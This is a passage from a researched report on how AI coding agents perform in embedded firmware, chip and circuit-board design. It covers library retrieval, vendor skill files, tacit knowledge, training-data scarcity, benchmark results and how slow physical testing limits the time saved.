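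In Embedded Arena, documents chosen by experts helped on most tasks, but detailed feedback usually helped more. The expert notes in IoT-SkillsBench produced a larger gain than these documents, perhaps because the notes addressed mistakes the model was known to make. However, the two benchmarks used different tasks and models, so the difference may have other causes.

Retrieval can also catch some mistakes before anyone builds a circuit. DEVICES, the system in *LLM-Driven, Datasheet-Aware Automated Hardware Compatibility Verification* (2026), checks whether components are compatible using their datasheets and a plain description of how they connect. A check like this could have flagged the 5-volt clock module before an engineer attached it to the ESP32 board.

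### Learning from existing libraries

Programmers seldom start from a component's datasheet if somebody has already written a library (ready-made code) for it. Arduino's website lists more than 7,000 libraries. AutoEmbed, which came out in May 2026, retrieves its knowledge from them.

In *AutoEmbed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), the user first names the board, the components and the pins. For each component, the system finds five candidate libraries and ranks them by name, number of versions and compatibility with the board. A language model then reads the top-ranked library's code and examples and summarises how to use each function. When the user asks for a program, the system picks out only the relevant summaries.

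For one temperature sensor, the summary includes a check that the reading isn't −127, which the library returns when it can't reach the sensor. Without that check, a logger with a loose wire could record a temperature of −127°C.

With GPT-4o, AutoEmbed completed 86.5% of 355 tasks, which covered four boards and 71 types of component. A language model with no such help completed 56.4%, and Duinocode, an Arduino code generator with access to some library examples, completed 68.9%. AutoEmbed's gains over them were 30 and 18 percentage points, which the paper's summary reports as relative increases of 53.4% and 25.5%. AutoEmbed did worst on communication components such as radios, at 76.1%, because their libraries are more complicated.

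Retrieval accounts for only part of the gain, because AutoEmbed also compiles and flashes its programs, reads the log and makes corrections. Yang and colleagues measured how much each part improved the completion rate. Ranking the libraries improved it by 21% compared with taking the first search result, and the summaries improved it by 15% compared with giving the model one similar example. Testing and correcting improved it by 26%. Knowledge and feedback were therefore both important, at least for GPT-4o, which is now an old model.

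The scores also depend on how closely a program's function calls match those that human annotators chose. This is weaker evidence than watching the device, which the IoT-SkillsBench team did. Still, AutoEmbed produced two systems that the researchers put to use, a temperature monitor in a forest and a fan controller in a home. Each took about three minutes to produce.

### Texas Instruments' version

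Texas Instruments promoted its own agent for its chips in November 2026. The company's user guide, *AI Assistants*, explains how to connect Claude Code or Codex to CCStudio, its programming software. The product contains no new language model. Part of the product predates November, since Texas Instruments' *CCSTUDIO* lists AI-assisted project migration among the features of the August version.

The company supplies written guides to its boards and code libraries, with details such as pin assignments and jumper settings. It also builds some of its knowledge into tools. For example, an agent sets up a serial port through a configuration program that shows the permitted values and reports an error as soon as two settings conflict. The agent is much less likely to miss an error message than a sentence in a manual.

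The skill files cover longer jobs, such as moving a program from another company's microcontroller to one from Texas Instruments. The agent compares the two chips, writes a plan and waits for the user's approval. It adapts the code until the code compiles, then marks the project as built but not yet tested on hardware. Users have to check the pins against the schematic and the clock and baud-rate calculations themselves.

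A second skill file helps the user test the result on a real board. O'Shei wanted a way to feed measurements from the test bench back to the model, and the guide shows this is already possible. The agent can use a debugger, a serial link and one bench instrument, such as an oscilloscope or a logic analyser. The user makes the connections and confirms them before the tests begin, because a wrong connection can destroy the board.

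This design sensibly combines written knowledge with access to the device. But a manufacturer's guide describes how a product should work, and O'Shei was commenting on the launch rather than reporting a test. An independent trial on IoT-SkillsBench's tasks would show how much the company's files add to what Claude Code and Codex can already do.

### What no document contains

An errata list includes only faults that somebody has already found. The first team to meet a fault has to take measurements. The elk camera's team found and described a fault in a radio chip, so other agents can now look it up.

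Documents also describe a type of component, but an agent has to work with a particular one. Somebody may have moved a jumper, damaged a pin or bought a clone. The Texas Instruments guide lists a board's jumper settings, but it can't show where the jumpers are today. For the same reason, under the company's testing procedure, the user confirms the wiring again when work resumes after a break. The quickest solution for the rotary encoder is to turn the knob and see which way the program counts.

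An agent should also avoid treating one board's behaviour as a general rule. For example, if an agent changed its notes to match EmbedGym's cloned compass chip, its next program could fail on a genuine chip. DS2Agent avoids this by storing measurements separately from datasheet facts and recording which physical device and software each measurement came from. If a chip reports an unexpected identity code, DS2Agent leaves the documented code unchanged and records the difference, which can prompt someone to check whether the chip is the right part.

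### Know-how that is hard to write down

Engineers also have tacit knowledge, a term from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, most people can pick out a friend's face in a crowd but can't explain how.

Some of this know-how could easily be written down but hasn't been. For instance, a technician could tell a colleague or an agent about a loose connector in one sentence. Much of the expertise in IoT-SkillsBench was probably like this. The engineers had learned about the pitfalls from experience, and the agent avoided most of them once the engineers wrote them down.

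Other know-how is hard to write down. Polanyi's best-known example is riding a bicycle. A cyclist who starts to fall steers towards that side, along a curve that depends on the speed and the lean. Polanyi could state this rule precisely, but nobody learns to ride by memorising it. Soldering a tiny component is similar, because the written steps don't include how the iron feels or how the solder looks at the right moment.

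Written instructions can cover more of an expert's skill when somebody finds a way to measure it. For example, a vibration sensor could give an agent a number in place of the sound a machinist listens for. The agent would then need only a limit for that number.

### A trial with 153 beginners

An agent that can't do physical work can write instructions for a person. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how well beginners do practical work with such help. The trial is indirect evidence about coding agents because it measured people following written help, and the models that gave it have since been replaced. It is still useful because it was large, randomised and took place in a real laboratory.

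The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without language models and 77 to use the internet with the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Both groups had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025 to work on five laboratory tasks without an instructor. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group each participant was in.

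The main measure was how many people completed a core sequence of three tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%), so there was no sign of a benefit. But so few people finished that a moderate benefit could easily have gone undetected. Specialists and experienced forecasters had expected 27% to finish with language models and 12% without.

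The other results slightly favoured language models. The group that had them did better on four of the five tasks. On one of these, 69% succeeded compared with 55% of the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance. More of the group with language models also reached each intermediate step, except for one of the 22. In an analysis added afterwards, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that language models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 times, which would mean that the models made success less likely, to 2.62 times.

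Some of the evidence fits the idea that the work depended on know-how that is hard to write down. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any other resource, including language models. A video can show how an experienced person moves and what a good result looks like, even if that person couldn't describe either in words. Participants who used the models more did no better on the one task where the researchers could check this.

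But tacit knowledge doesn't explain every failure. Hong and colleagues expected one task to be hard because people usually learn the skills for it from a mentor, yet more than half of the participants managed it even without language models. Participants had more trouble with a task that required exact written information, because the models often recommended the wrong materials and beginners couldn't easily recognise the mistakes. Better models could prevent such mistakes without anyone writing down a manual skill.

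A person with some experience may get much more out of the same kind of help, as Svensson did when building the synthesizer from Claude's guide. Svensson measured the components before ordering the board, which a beginner might not have thought to do.

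## Does scarce training data limit what models can learn from text?

Skill files can supply missing facts, but some engineers think the main obstacle is that models have too few examples to learn from, because few professional hardware designs are public. Scarce training data does hurt performance. In tests published in 2026, models that did well in common programming languages failed almost completely in languages they had hardly seen. But the best agents made up nearly all of the difference once they could run their code freely, and companies have begun making the missing training material themselves.

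### The argument from scarcity

Quilter made the case for scarcity in its September 2026 reply to OpenAI's board-layout video. Its layout software learns from generated problems instead of human designs, so the company benefits if customers believe that language models are short of material. The argument has four steps:

1. Language models learn from what people have published.
2. Most professional board designs are proprietary, so the public ones are largely hobby projects.
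3. Engineers rarely publish their failures together with the repairs.
4. A model can't learn from text what nobody has written down.

If all four are true, a language model can't learn professional board design from text, however large the model is.

A finished hardware design doesn't record the failures that led to it. Suppose an engineer puts a capacitor 20 mm from a chip's power pin, finds when first testing the board that the chip keeps restarting, and moves the capacitor to 2 mm. The published file shows the capacitor at 2 mm, but not that anyone tried 20 mm or what happened. A public software project usually keeps the faulty version, the bug report and the fix. Quilter adds that hardware failures are expensive to create on purpose, since each one takes a round of fabrication and assembly.

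Some products would have too few examples to learn from even if none were secret. In Sequoia Capital's 2025 interview *From Data Centers to Dyson Spheres*, former Airbus technology chief Paul Eremenko says a model should ideally train on millions of aircraft designs to predict what happens when a designer makes an airliner's wing 10% larger. He estimates that there have been perhaps a thousand designs since the Wright brothers. Eremenko now runs P-1 AI, which generates artificial training data for engineering, so he has a financial interest in the claim that real data is scarce.

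### How much is public

The best figures are for chip design, where engineers describe digital circuits in languages such as Verilog. *ML For Hardware Design Interpretability* (Baartmans, Ensinger and colleagues, 2025) reports that GitHub, the largest public site for sharing code, had 155 million Java files and 95.4 million Python files, compared with 1.2 million in Verilog and 465,000 in its extension SystemVerilog. That is about 57 Python files for every file in the two hardware languages together.

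Much of the public Verilog isn't suitable for training a commercial model. In *OpenRTLSet*, Wang, Wan and colleagues (2026) used only code with licences that allow any use and collected 131,000 modules, the building blocks of a Verilog design. They describe this as the largest fully open collection. About 102,000 modules came from Verilog files, and the rest were translated from other languages.

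Collections of circuit boards are far smaller:

- *SchGen* (2026) assembled 1,390 schematics from the electronics retailer SparkFun.
- *PCBnet* (2026) calls itself large-scale with just over 300 designs.
- *PCB-Bench* includes 174 complete projects, and notes that academic experiments on boards typically use fewer than 20.

One reason public board designs are scarce is their cost. *PCB-Bench* puts the labour for a design at $0.20 to $0.50 per pin, so a board with 1,000 pins represents $200 to $500 of work before anyone has built or tested it. Companies have little reason to give that work away. The board datasets are researchers' selections, though, and the public has access to more boards than they contain, so comparing 95.4 million Python files with 174 boards would not show how much scarcer board designs are.

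Public PLC code is scarce, although there are no good counts of it. *Bridging the PLC Binary Analysis Gap* (2025), which concerns compiled PLC programs, gives three reasons for the scarcity: many of the programs control critical infrastructure, companies regard them as intellectual property, and each vendor has its own format.

### What a shortage should cost

Researchers have measured how text prediction improves with more data. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 models and fitted a formula, usually called the Chinchilla scaling law after one of the models:

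loss = E + A ÷ N^0.34 + B ÷ D^0.28

The loss measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. N is the number of adjustable values in the model, D is the amount of training text, and A and B are constants. E is the part of the loss that remains no matter how large the model is or how much text it trains on.

Only the last term depends on data. Halving it means doubling D^0.28, which takes 2^(1/0.28), or about 12, times as much data. Halving it again would take about 140 times the original amount. A later re-analysis by Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) put the exponent nearer 0.37, which would reduce the factor of 12 to about 7. Either way, the returns diminish quickly, and a field with little data is unlikely to catch up by doubling it.

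Suppose a model learned Python only from Python files and Verilog only from Verilog files, all of the same length. Verilog would have 57 times less data, so the law's last term would be about three times as large for it (57^0.28 ≈ 3.1). This is only an illustration, because the law describes general text and predicts loss, not the share of programs that work. Code may also follow a different curve. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) cites earlier work showing that models need considerably more data to learn code than ordinary language.

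*QiMeng-CRUX* (2025) provides direct evidence that more examples still help with hardware. It trained a model on different amounts of Verilog data, from 20,000 to 165,000 examples, and accuracy rose steadily over the whole range. This supports the idea that a specialised model is short of data. It doesn't show how much scarce data limits a large general model, because such a model can apply what it has learned from other languages.

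### Does skill transfer to rare languages?

The calculation for Verilog assumed that a model learns each language separately. *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?* (Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota, 2026) tested this assumption by translating 227 hard problems into nine languages. Two of the languages, Gleam and MoonBit, were so new that the models' training data contained almost no code written in them. The table gives the results for o3-mini, an OpenAI model whose training data end in October 2023.

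| Language | GitHub projects, July 2025 | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 21,500,000 | 88.9% |
| Java | 18,700,000 | 86.4% |
| R | 981,000 | 80.1% |
| Lua | 517,000 | 69.1% |
| Haskell | 155,000 | 84.0% |
| Julia | 81,000 | 73.2% |
| Racket | 22,200 | 52.1% |
| Gleam | 2,900 | 0.2% |
| MoonBit | 400 | 1.1% |

Python has about 140 times as many projects as Haskell, yet o3-mini solved only 5 percentage points fewer problems in Haskell. A moderate shortage of training data therefore hurts a good model only slightly. In the languages with the least data, performance collapses. Most failures in those languages were syntax errors, up to 90% for o3-mini in Gleam, so the code often failed before its logic could be tested.

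Giagnorio and colleagues partly made up for scarce training data by training two open models further on 18,767 Gleam files, 3,609 MoonBit files and the languages' documentation. The models then solved around 15% of the hard problems. They solved more than 25% when the researchers also restored their ability to follow instructions, by adding the difference in weights between an ordinary model and its instruction-trained version. A company with its own programming language could afford to do this, though a model that solves about a quarter of hard problems is still a poor assistant.

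The models in the first comparison had no manual and could not run their code, which is unusual for a coding agent. Two experiments with stranger languages show how much that matters. In *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026), the best models solved all 80 short problems in Python, then tried the same problems in five languages invented as jokes or puzzles. Brainfuck, for instance, has only eight commands, which move along a row of memory cells and change the numbers in them. The models had the documentation and, in some conditions, up to five attempts with error messages, but none solved more than 11.2% of the problems in any of these languages.

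*Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026) then repeated the test on four of the languages with full coding agents. The agents could keep files, run their programs any number of times and make three submissions per problem. Both experiments tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting.

| Language | GPT-5.4, best result without an agent | GPT-5.4 as an agent |
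|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | 6.2% | 98.8% |
| Befunge-98 | 11.2% | 100% |
| Whitespace | 0% | 100% |
| Shakespeare | 2.5% | 100% |

The model's training data hadn't changed, so scarcity alone can't explain the low scores in the middle column. According to their logs, the strongest agents often got around the scarcity in Brainfuck and Befunge-98 by writing a Python program that generated the code they needed. On one Brainfuck problem, Claude Opus 4.6 submitted 1,884 characters of handwritten code, which failed. It then wrote a Python generator whose 24,500-character output passed every test. The generator could name memory cells and reuse arithmetic routines, which the agent had to keep track of without labels when it wrote Brainfuck directly.

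When Sharma and colleagues banned such generators, GPT-5.4 solved 29 of the 80 Brainfuck problems, down from 79, and Opus 4.6 solved 27, down from 64. The agents had transferred their skill in a common language to Brainfuck, but largely through generators they built during the task.

Weaker agents couldn't do this by themselves. Kimi K2.5 averaged 11.3% across the four languages and Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 24.7%, although both do nearly as well as the leaders on a popular Python benchmark. Written advice to use a generator didn't raise Claude Sonnet 4.6's Brainfuck score, but a small library of Python routines raised it from 12 problems to 64. Haiku solved only seven problems even with the library. The gap between good and mediocre agents may therefore be much wider on an unfamiliar chip than in ordinary programming.

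These languages are an extreme case, but an easy one in that their rules fit on a few pages and an interpreter gives an exact answer almost immediately and for free. A new microcontroller with a good simulator is fairly similar. When a board has to go to a factory, the agent can't get feedback that quickly or cheaply, so it can't substitute an afternoon of its own practice for years of other people's.

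### Chip design as a test case

Hardware languages offer a more relevant comparison, though a messier one. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Natural Language to Silicon*, gave GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash 202 circuit tasks in each of six languages. Their published pass rates leave out designs that failed to compile. Counting those as failures gives the following averages for the three models:

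| Language | Circuits that worked in simulation |
|---|---|
| Verilog | 85% |
| VHDL | 62% |
| Chisel | 53% |
| Bluespec | 53% |
| PyMTL3 | 43% |
| C, converted to Verilog by a tool | 5% |

Verilog is the most common hardware language in public code, so its lead is what we would expect if scarce training data limits models. But Fu and colleagues inferred the effect of training data rather than measuring it. The last row also shows that such a table can mislead. Models know C extremely well, and nearly all of their C code converted successfully, but it failed because the converted circuits used different start and finish signals from the ones the tests expected.

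*MHRC-Bench* (2026) found the reverse order with a different kind of test, in which models filled in missing code in existing hardware projects. They did best on C-like code, with pass rates of 48% to 72%, and worst on VHDL, at under 23%.

*ChipBench* (2026) comes closer to separating knowledge of a language from knowledge of hardware. Models described the same chip modules in Verilog and as Python programs that should behave identically. They were 5% to 20% more accurate in Python on simple modules, as one would expect if familiarity with the language helps, but did worse in Python on complex ones. A model that knows a language almost perfectly can still fail to work out what a circuit should do on each clock cycle. More Verilog files would help with that only if models could learn circuit behaviour from them as well as grammar.

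Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) at the chip maker NVIDIA are more pessimistic, concluding that what a model learned in its original training strictly limits its ability. In *How LLMs Fail and Generalize in RTL Coding for Hardware Design?*, they report that the best models level off at 90.8% on VerilogEval, a standard test, and that the remaining failures persist however often a model tries. They may be right, but repeated attempts without new information are a weak test of a limit, as GPT-5.4's scores of zero and then 100% in Whitespace show. Some persistent failures could also come from unclear task descriptions.

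Familiarity with particular designs also seems to matter. In *ArchXBench* (2025), models occasionally produced a working circuit for AES, a widely published encryption method, but always failed on the Dadda multiplier, a less common circuit for multiplying numbers. This is only weak evidence, because the two circuits differ in more than their popularity.

Training on closely related material can partly make up for scarce data. *hdl2v* (2025) improved models' Verilog by training them on designs in other hardware languages paired with equivalent Verilog. *Beyond Language Boundaries* (2025) found that extra training on Java and Python helped an older model summarise and search code in four rarer languages, including Haskell and Swift. Neither result extends to board layouts, which have no close relative among common programming languages.

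For PLCs, the shortage is narrower than the lack of public code suggests. *Vendor-Aware Industrial Agents* (Kersting and Rummel, 2025) reports that general models can already write standard PLC code but lack information about each manufacturer's ready-made function blocks and the customer's existing project. Kersting and Rummel supplied this information through retrieval and automatic compiling, and got good code from large models without retraining them. In this case, the models mostly lacked facts that a manual can supply.

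### Training material from experts

An AI company can pay for training data that isn't public or find a partner that has it, a possibility the scarcity argument leaves out. In December 2025, Anthropic described such a project with Diode Computers, the company that later worked with it on the three prototype devices. Claude had to produce a reference design, which is a chip with all the supporting parts it needs to run. It received the chip's documentation, the manual for Diode's circuit language and a few examples. Its usual mistakes were missing details in the datasheet, misreading the example schematics or misusing the language.

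Grading the designs was difficult because more than one can be right. Suppose a chip needs at least 22 microfarads (µF) of capacitance between its power pin and ground. An answer key that listed one 22 µF capacitor would reject a design with two of 10 µF and one of 4.7 µF, although these add up to 24.7 µF. Diode and Anthropic therefore wrote tests that checked the requirement instead of the parts. This makes much better use of an expert's time than producing a finished design, which is only one example, because a good test can grade thousands of attempts, including failures that no engineer would have published.

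Anthropic used the tests to improve the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and later models. It then had Diode's engineers compare designs without knowing which model had produced them. The engineers preferred Sonnet 4.5's designs to Sonnet 4's by 82% to 18%, and to those of Opus 4, a larger model, by 60% to 40%. Anthropic's summary that they preferred the new model "8 out of 10 times" fits only the comparison with Sonnet 4.

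The result is encouraging but doesn't show how much the experts' work contributed. Sonnet 4.5 was a better model in many other ways, and Anthropic didn't compare it with a version trained without Diode's tests. Anthropic also didn't report the number of comparisons. If there were 50, a split at least as uneven as 60–40 would occur about one time in five even if the engineers had no preference. The engineers were also judging designs on paper, so their preferences don't show how many would have worked.

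Diode's side of the project shows how a company can make a rare task resemble a common one. According to Ur Rehman, Diode based its circuit language on a restricted form of Python because models are already good at Python. Claude then drafted reference designs from datasheets, software checked them, Claude corrected the serious faults, and people reviewed the results. In two weeks this produced about 250 designs, which Diode published and which also contributed to Claude's training. A reference design is much smaller than a complete board, but the speed suggests that public collections are small partly because people had made little effort to enlarge them.

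Diode also has a private library of more valuable modules. Each includes a tested layout, manufacturing data and notes from earlier projects, and some have been through environmental testing and volume production. These records, which are missing according to the scarcity argument, exist inside companies, where a model can use them without having trained on them. Eremenko expects P-1 AI's agent to learn in a similar way from its customers' records, including their quality failures. It is uncertain whether many companies will agree to this, because manufacturers are especially reluctant to share records of past failures.

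### Practice in place of records

Unlike imitation, reinforcement learning doesn't need examples of good work, only problems with a reliable score. Quilter's favourite example is DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go from the rules alone and beat an earlier version trained on human games by 100 games to 0. A comparison model trained on human games learned faster at first but levelled off at a lower standard. Quilter trains its layout software on artificial problems scored by physics simulations, so a failed board wastes some computing time instead of a factory order.

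This weakens Quilter's argument. If simulated practice can replace proprietary designs for Quilter's software, a shortage of designs can't by itself rule out language models, because their developers can use simulators too. Quilter separately objects that language models handle geometry badly, but that objection is about the kind of model and would apply even if every board design were public.

Chip-design researchers already rely heavily on artificial data. According to *VeriLadder* (2026), an older OpenAI model wrote the instructions and code for about 27,000 examples in one dataset, RTLCoder. *VeriLadder* also compares datasets by whether they include causes of failure and repaired code, so at least some researchers are now recording the mistakes that human engineers leave out. Coding agents produce such records as they work. The EmbedGym tests alone generated more than 14,000 attempts,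 many with a fault, a measurement and a repair in the log.

Converting ordinary software into hardware designs has been less productive. Wang and colleagues started with about 103,000 public C and C++ projects. Around 12,000 were left after they removed code that can't become a circuit, and only about 1,000 of those converted successfully, yielding 24,000 Verilog modules. But a 32-billion-parameter model trained on the complete collection, with descriptions written by the language model DeepSeek-R1, solved more VerilogEval problems on the first attempt than it did when trained on an older set of 11,000 modules. The gain was 5.7 percentage points in one version of the benchmark and 9.7 in another.

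An automatic checker can also help without any training. *PCBSchemaGen* (2026) uses one to guide models as they write schematics, and GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 94.0% and 94.3% of its tests. On HWE-Bench, no model passed more than 8.15%, including Gemini 3.1 Pro. The benchmarks have different tasks and standards, so the checker can't explain the whole difference, but neither can Gemini's training data, which was the same in both tests. Adding a new chip to *PCBSchemaGen* requires its datasheet, an automated extraction and an expert's review.

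### Where reality returns

A model trained against a checker learns whatever the checker rewards, even if the checker misses some errors. For example, many ceramic capacitors lose capacitance under a steady voltage, and a small one labelled 22 µF may provide only about 10 µF at 5 volts. If the test for at least 22 µF adds up the labelled values, a design with one such capacitor passes. More training won't correct the mistake, because the model is never penalised for it, and might make it worse if the scoring also favours small, cheap parts.

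Once engineers know about the missing effect, they can add it to the simulation by using the manufacturer's curves or by varying the capacitance between, say, 40% and 100% of the labeled value. A design then has to work across the whole range. But somebody has to think of each variation first, and the faults that surprise people at bring-up are ones nobody anticipated, such as the first wrong byte from the elk camera's radio chip.

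The size of the gap depends on the kind of work. Digital behaviour is easy to imitate exactly, and EmbedGym's simulator almost always matched real boards. Chip designs are in between. *Large Language Model for Verilog Code Generation* (2025), a review, warns that models often write code that works in simulation but fails synthesis, the step that turns it into actual logic gates. Fu and colleagues found this less often, with 83% to 100% of the circuits that worked in simulation also fitting on a small reprogrammable chip, depending on the language and model. Their check ended with the layout software and didn't include a powered chip.

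Heat, radio interference, friction and wear are much harder to simulate accurately. Eremenko's plan for P-1 AI reflects this. The company started with home cooling systems, partly because their physics is easy to simplify, then moved on to data-centre cooling, which has around 1,000 different parts compared with about a million in an aircraft. He expected to increase the complexity tenfold each year and to need a separate set of artificial data for each type of product, at least at first. Creating this data to replace records that were never published would take a lot of work. The need for separate datasets also suggests that he doesn't expect knowledge of air conditioners to transfer to wings by itself.

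### Can text alone teach anything about the world?

Some philosophers and linguists think that even unlimited text would restrict what models can learn. In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller distinguish the form of language, such as letters on a page, from its meaning, which connects the form to something outside language. They argue that a system trained only on form has no way to learn that connection.

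Their best-known illustration is a thought experiment about an octopus. Two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns which messages tend to follow which, and eventually cuts the cable and answers in one person's place. It does well at small talk, but then the other person reports a bear attack and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus has never seen a bear or a stick, so it can't work out what would help. In a second example, a model has read all the Java code on GitHub but has never seen any program's inputs and outputs, so it has no basis for working out what a program does when it runs.

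If this is right, training on more datasheets would never be enough. A model could learn that "decoupling capacitor" often appears near "place close to the pin" without connecting either phrase to a drop in voltage.

One reply is that much of a word's meaning lies in its relations to other words. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, argue that people also understand many things they have never encountered from how those things relate to other ideas. Hardly any engineers have seen an electron, and their idea of current comes largely from equations, diagrams and how these fit together. A model can learn a good deal of that from text.

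Experiments on the internal activity of trained models also count against the octopus story. Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small model only on lists of Othello moves, without showing it a board or the rules. They could still read the position of the pieces from the model's internal activity, and when they altered that activity to represent a different position, the model's next moves changed to fit the new position. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, found that a simple formula could recover the approximate latitude and longitude of places from the activity inside Llama 2, a model trained on text. Text evidently contains enough information about the world for a model to reconstruct parts of it.

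A model can predict familiar cases accurately without having learned the rule that would cover new ones. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa and colleagues (2025) trained a model on the orbits of simulated planets. It predicted the orbits well, but when they adapted it to predict the forces between the bodies, the law it had apparently learned was not Newton's and changed from one sample to another. This matters in engineering because each new circuit board is a little different. It is also a reason to let the agent call a circuit simulator, which has the correct equations built in.

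Bender and Koller's argument applies only to systems that learn from form alone, and current coding agents don't. Their models learn from images as well as text, and in reinforcement learning they write programs and receive the results, which are missing from the Java example. An agent on LoopHIL's radio bench that changes a timer value and then reads a new frequency connects a symbol to an event in the world, even though the frequency arrives as text. The connection is narrow because the agent learns nothing about what the instrument doesn't measure, but people can broaden it by adding instruments and tests.

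### Progress and an experiment that would identify the cause

Claude's score on PCB Gym rose sharply between two versions, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed ceiling because the supply of public professional board designs can't have grown much in that time. The public designs may have been enough for a better model, Anthropic may have found another source of training, or the supply of designs may never have been the main constraint. Anthropic's earlier work with Diode makes another source of training plausible. But better image reading, longer reasoning or improved tools could each have produced the same rise, and we can't tell which from the score alone. Progress on small boards also doesn't show whether a ceiling exists for dense, high-speed boards, where public examples are scarcest.

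The gap between chip platforms in EmbedBench is ambiguous in the same way. Models did badly with ESP-IDF in 2025, but the framework is both harder to use than Arduino's and less common in public code. To separate the two causes, researchers would have to give agents the same task on a well-known chip and an obscure one. Agents would need access to the same sensor, debug probe and logic analyser on both boards, and equally good official manuals for both chips, so that only the number of public examples differed.

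Real chips rarely match closely in capability and difficulty, but researchers could make a pair that does. They could load a copy of a popular microcontroller onto a reprogrammable chip, then rename its registers, move them to new addresses and rearrange the bits. The new chip would be exactly as capable and as difficult as the original, with a complete manual but no public examples. If agents succeeded on 90% of tasks with the original and 75% with the copy, about 100 tasks on each would usually be enough to detect the difference.

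The team would run every task with and without the manual, and with and without the test bench, always treating the two chips alike.

| Result | Likely obstacle on the unfamiliar chip |
|---|---|
| The manual alone closes the gap | Missing facts |
| The gap closes only when agents can also test on the board | Lack of practice, which feedback can replace |
| A gap remains with both the manual and the board | Lack of practice, which feedback can't fully replace |
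| There is no gap even without the manual or the board | A flaw in the experiment, since agents could only guess the new addresses |

Repeating the experiment with older and newer models would show whether the newer ones depend less on examples. The results with GPT-5.4 and the puzzle languages suggest that the best agents would close most of the gap on firmware, where each test takes seconds. A matching experiment on board layout would be far more informative about Quilter's argument, but a factory would have to make a board for each attempt.

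## How much time do agents save when physical tests stay slow?

Claude designed Svensson's synthesizer board in about half an hour, and the factory took about a week to deliver it. A faster agent shortens most of the job when the device is already attached to the agent's computer. But if every attempt needs a new board, a machined part or a laboratory test, waiting soon takes up most of the schedule, and reducing the number of attempts saves more time than designing faster.

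### A 12-week project

Suppose a company takes 12 weeks to develop a board. Its engineers spend six weeks on design and order boards three times, because the first two versions have faults. Each order takes two weeks. The table shows what happens if an agent speeds up the design work.

| Design speed | Board orders | Design | Waiting | Total | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3 | 6 weeks | 6 weeks | 12 weeks | |
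| 10 times faster | 3 | 0.6 weeks | 6 weeks | 6.6 weeks | 1.8 times |
| 100 times faster | 3 | 0.06 weeks | 6 weeks | 6.1 weeks | 2.0 times |
| 10 times faster | 2 | 0.6 weeks | 4 weeks | 4.6 weeks | 2.6 times |
| 10 times faster | 1 | 0.6 weeks | 2 weeks | 2.6 weeks | 4.6 times |

Computer scientists call the rule behind the second and third rows Amdahl's law, after the engineer Gene Amdahl, who used it to explain why extra processors speed up a program less than people hope:

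gain = 1 ÷ (share of time that stays the same + share that gets faster ÷ speed-up)

Design took half of the original schedule, so making it ten times faster speeds up the whole project by a factor of 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 10), or about 1.8. Even instant design would only halve the schedule.

Once design takes 0.6 weeks, making it another ten times faster saves less than four days, while avoiding one board order saves two weeks. Slowing the agent down by a week for extra simulation and review is therefore worth it if that has a better than even chance of avoiding an order.

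### When the device is on the desk

On an attached bench, by contrast, the devices can account for little of the run time. With LoopHIL, Shah and colleagues' radio harness, the median run spent 132 seconds in the model, 44 in tools and 31 on the devices. Instant device responses would have shortened that run by about 15%, while a model twice as fast would have shortened it by about a third. Without LoopHIL, the devices took up an even smaller share, at 36 seconds out of about 316.

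These times leave out the work of building the bench. Large companies often develop their own test systems, and their engineers can spend months on them before running the first test, according to Embedded Computing Design's *Launching BootLoop Test* (2026). The article promotes a product meant to reduce this to days, so it may exaggerate how slow the usual method is. A company that tests firmware every day can spread the setup time over thousands of runs.

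### How long orders take

Two weeks is a reasonable estimate for getting a small board made. Altium's *PCB Manufacturers Offering the Shortest Turnaround Times* puts standard fabrication at two to eight weeks, although the fastest services can deliver in 24 hours. Machine time is only part of the wait. ProvenMetal, a startup that sells fast assembly, attributes delays to quoting, design review, buying parts and assembly. Agents could speed up some of the paperwork in these steps.

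Agents can do less about a part that nobody has in stock. In 2026, delivery times for some kinds of automotive memory exceed 58 weeks, according to Promwad's *Top 7 Mistakes in Hardware Product Scaling*. An agent could notice the shortage early and choose another part, but in some industries the change causes its own delay. Accuris, which sells software for managing components, warns that replacing one part in a military aircraft's electronics may require weeks of repeated qualification tests.

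Certification usually comes late in a project because the laboratory needs stable hardware and firmware in the final case. The design firm LA NPDT says in *Electronic product prototyping* that laboratories are booked weeks ahead and that a company whose product fails loses both the fee and the time. Even if an agent fixes the fault in an hour, the retest has to wait for another appointment.

Engineers call each new version of a circuit board after the first a respin. Siemens (2026), which sells board-design software, cites a study by the research firm Lifecycle Insights that found an average of 2.9 respins before volume production. Siemens estimates that each one takes roughly two weeks and costs more than $28,000 in materials. Supply Chain Connect's *The New “Shift-Left” Multi-Dimensional PCB Design-Verification Platform* also cites Lifecycle Insights for the 2.9 average, but gives 8.5 days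 and $44,000 per respin. In a 2025 survey by the trade magazine Circuits Assembly, nearly 60% of designers reported one to five respins a year, but this counts respins per designer, not per project.

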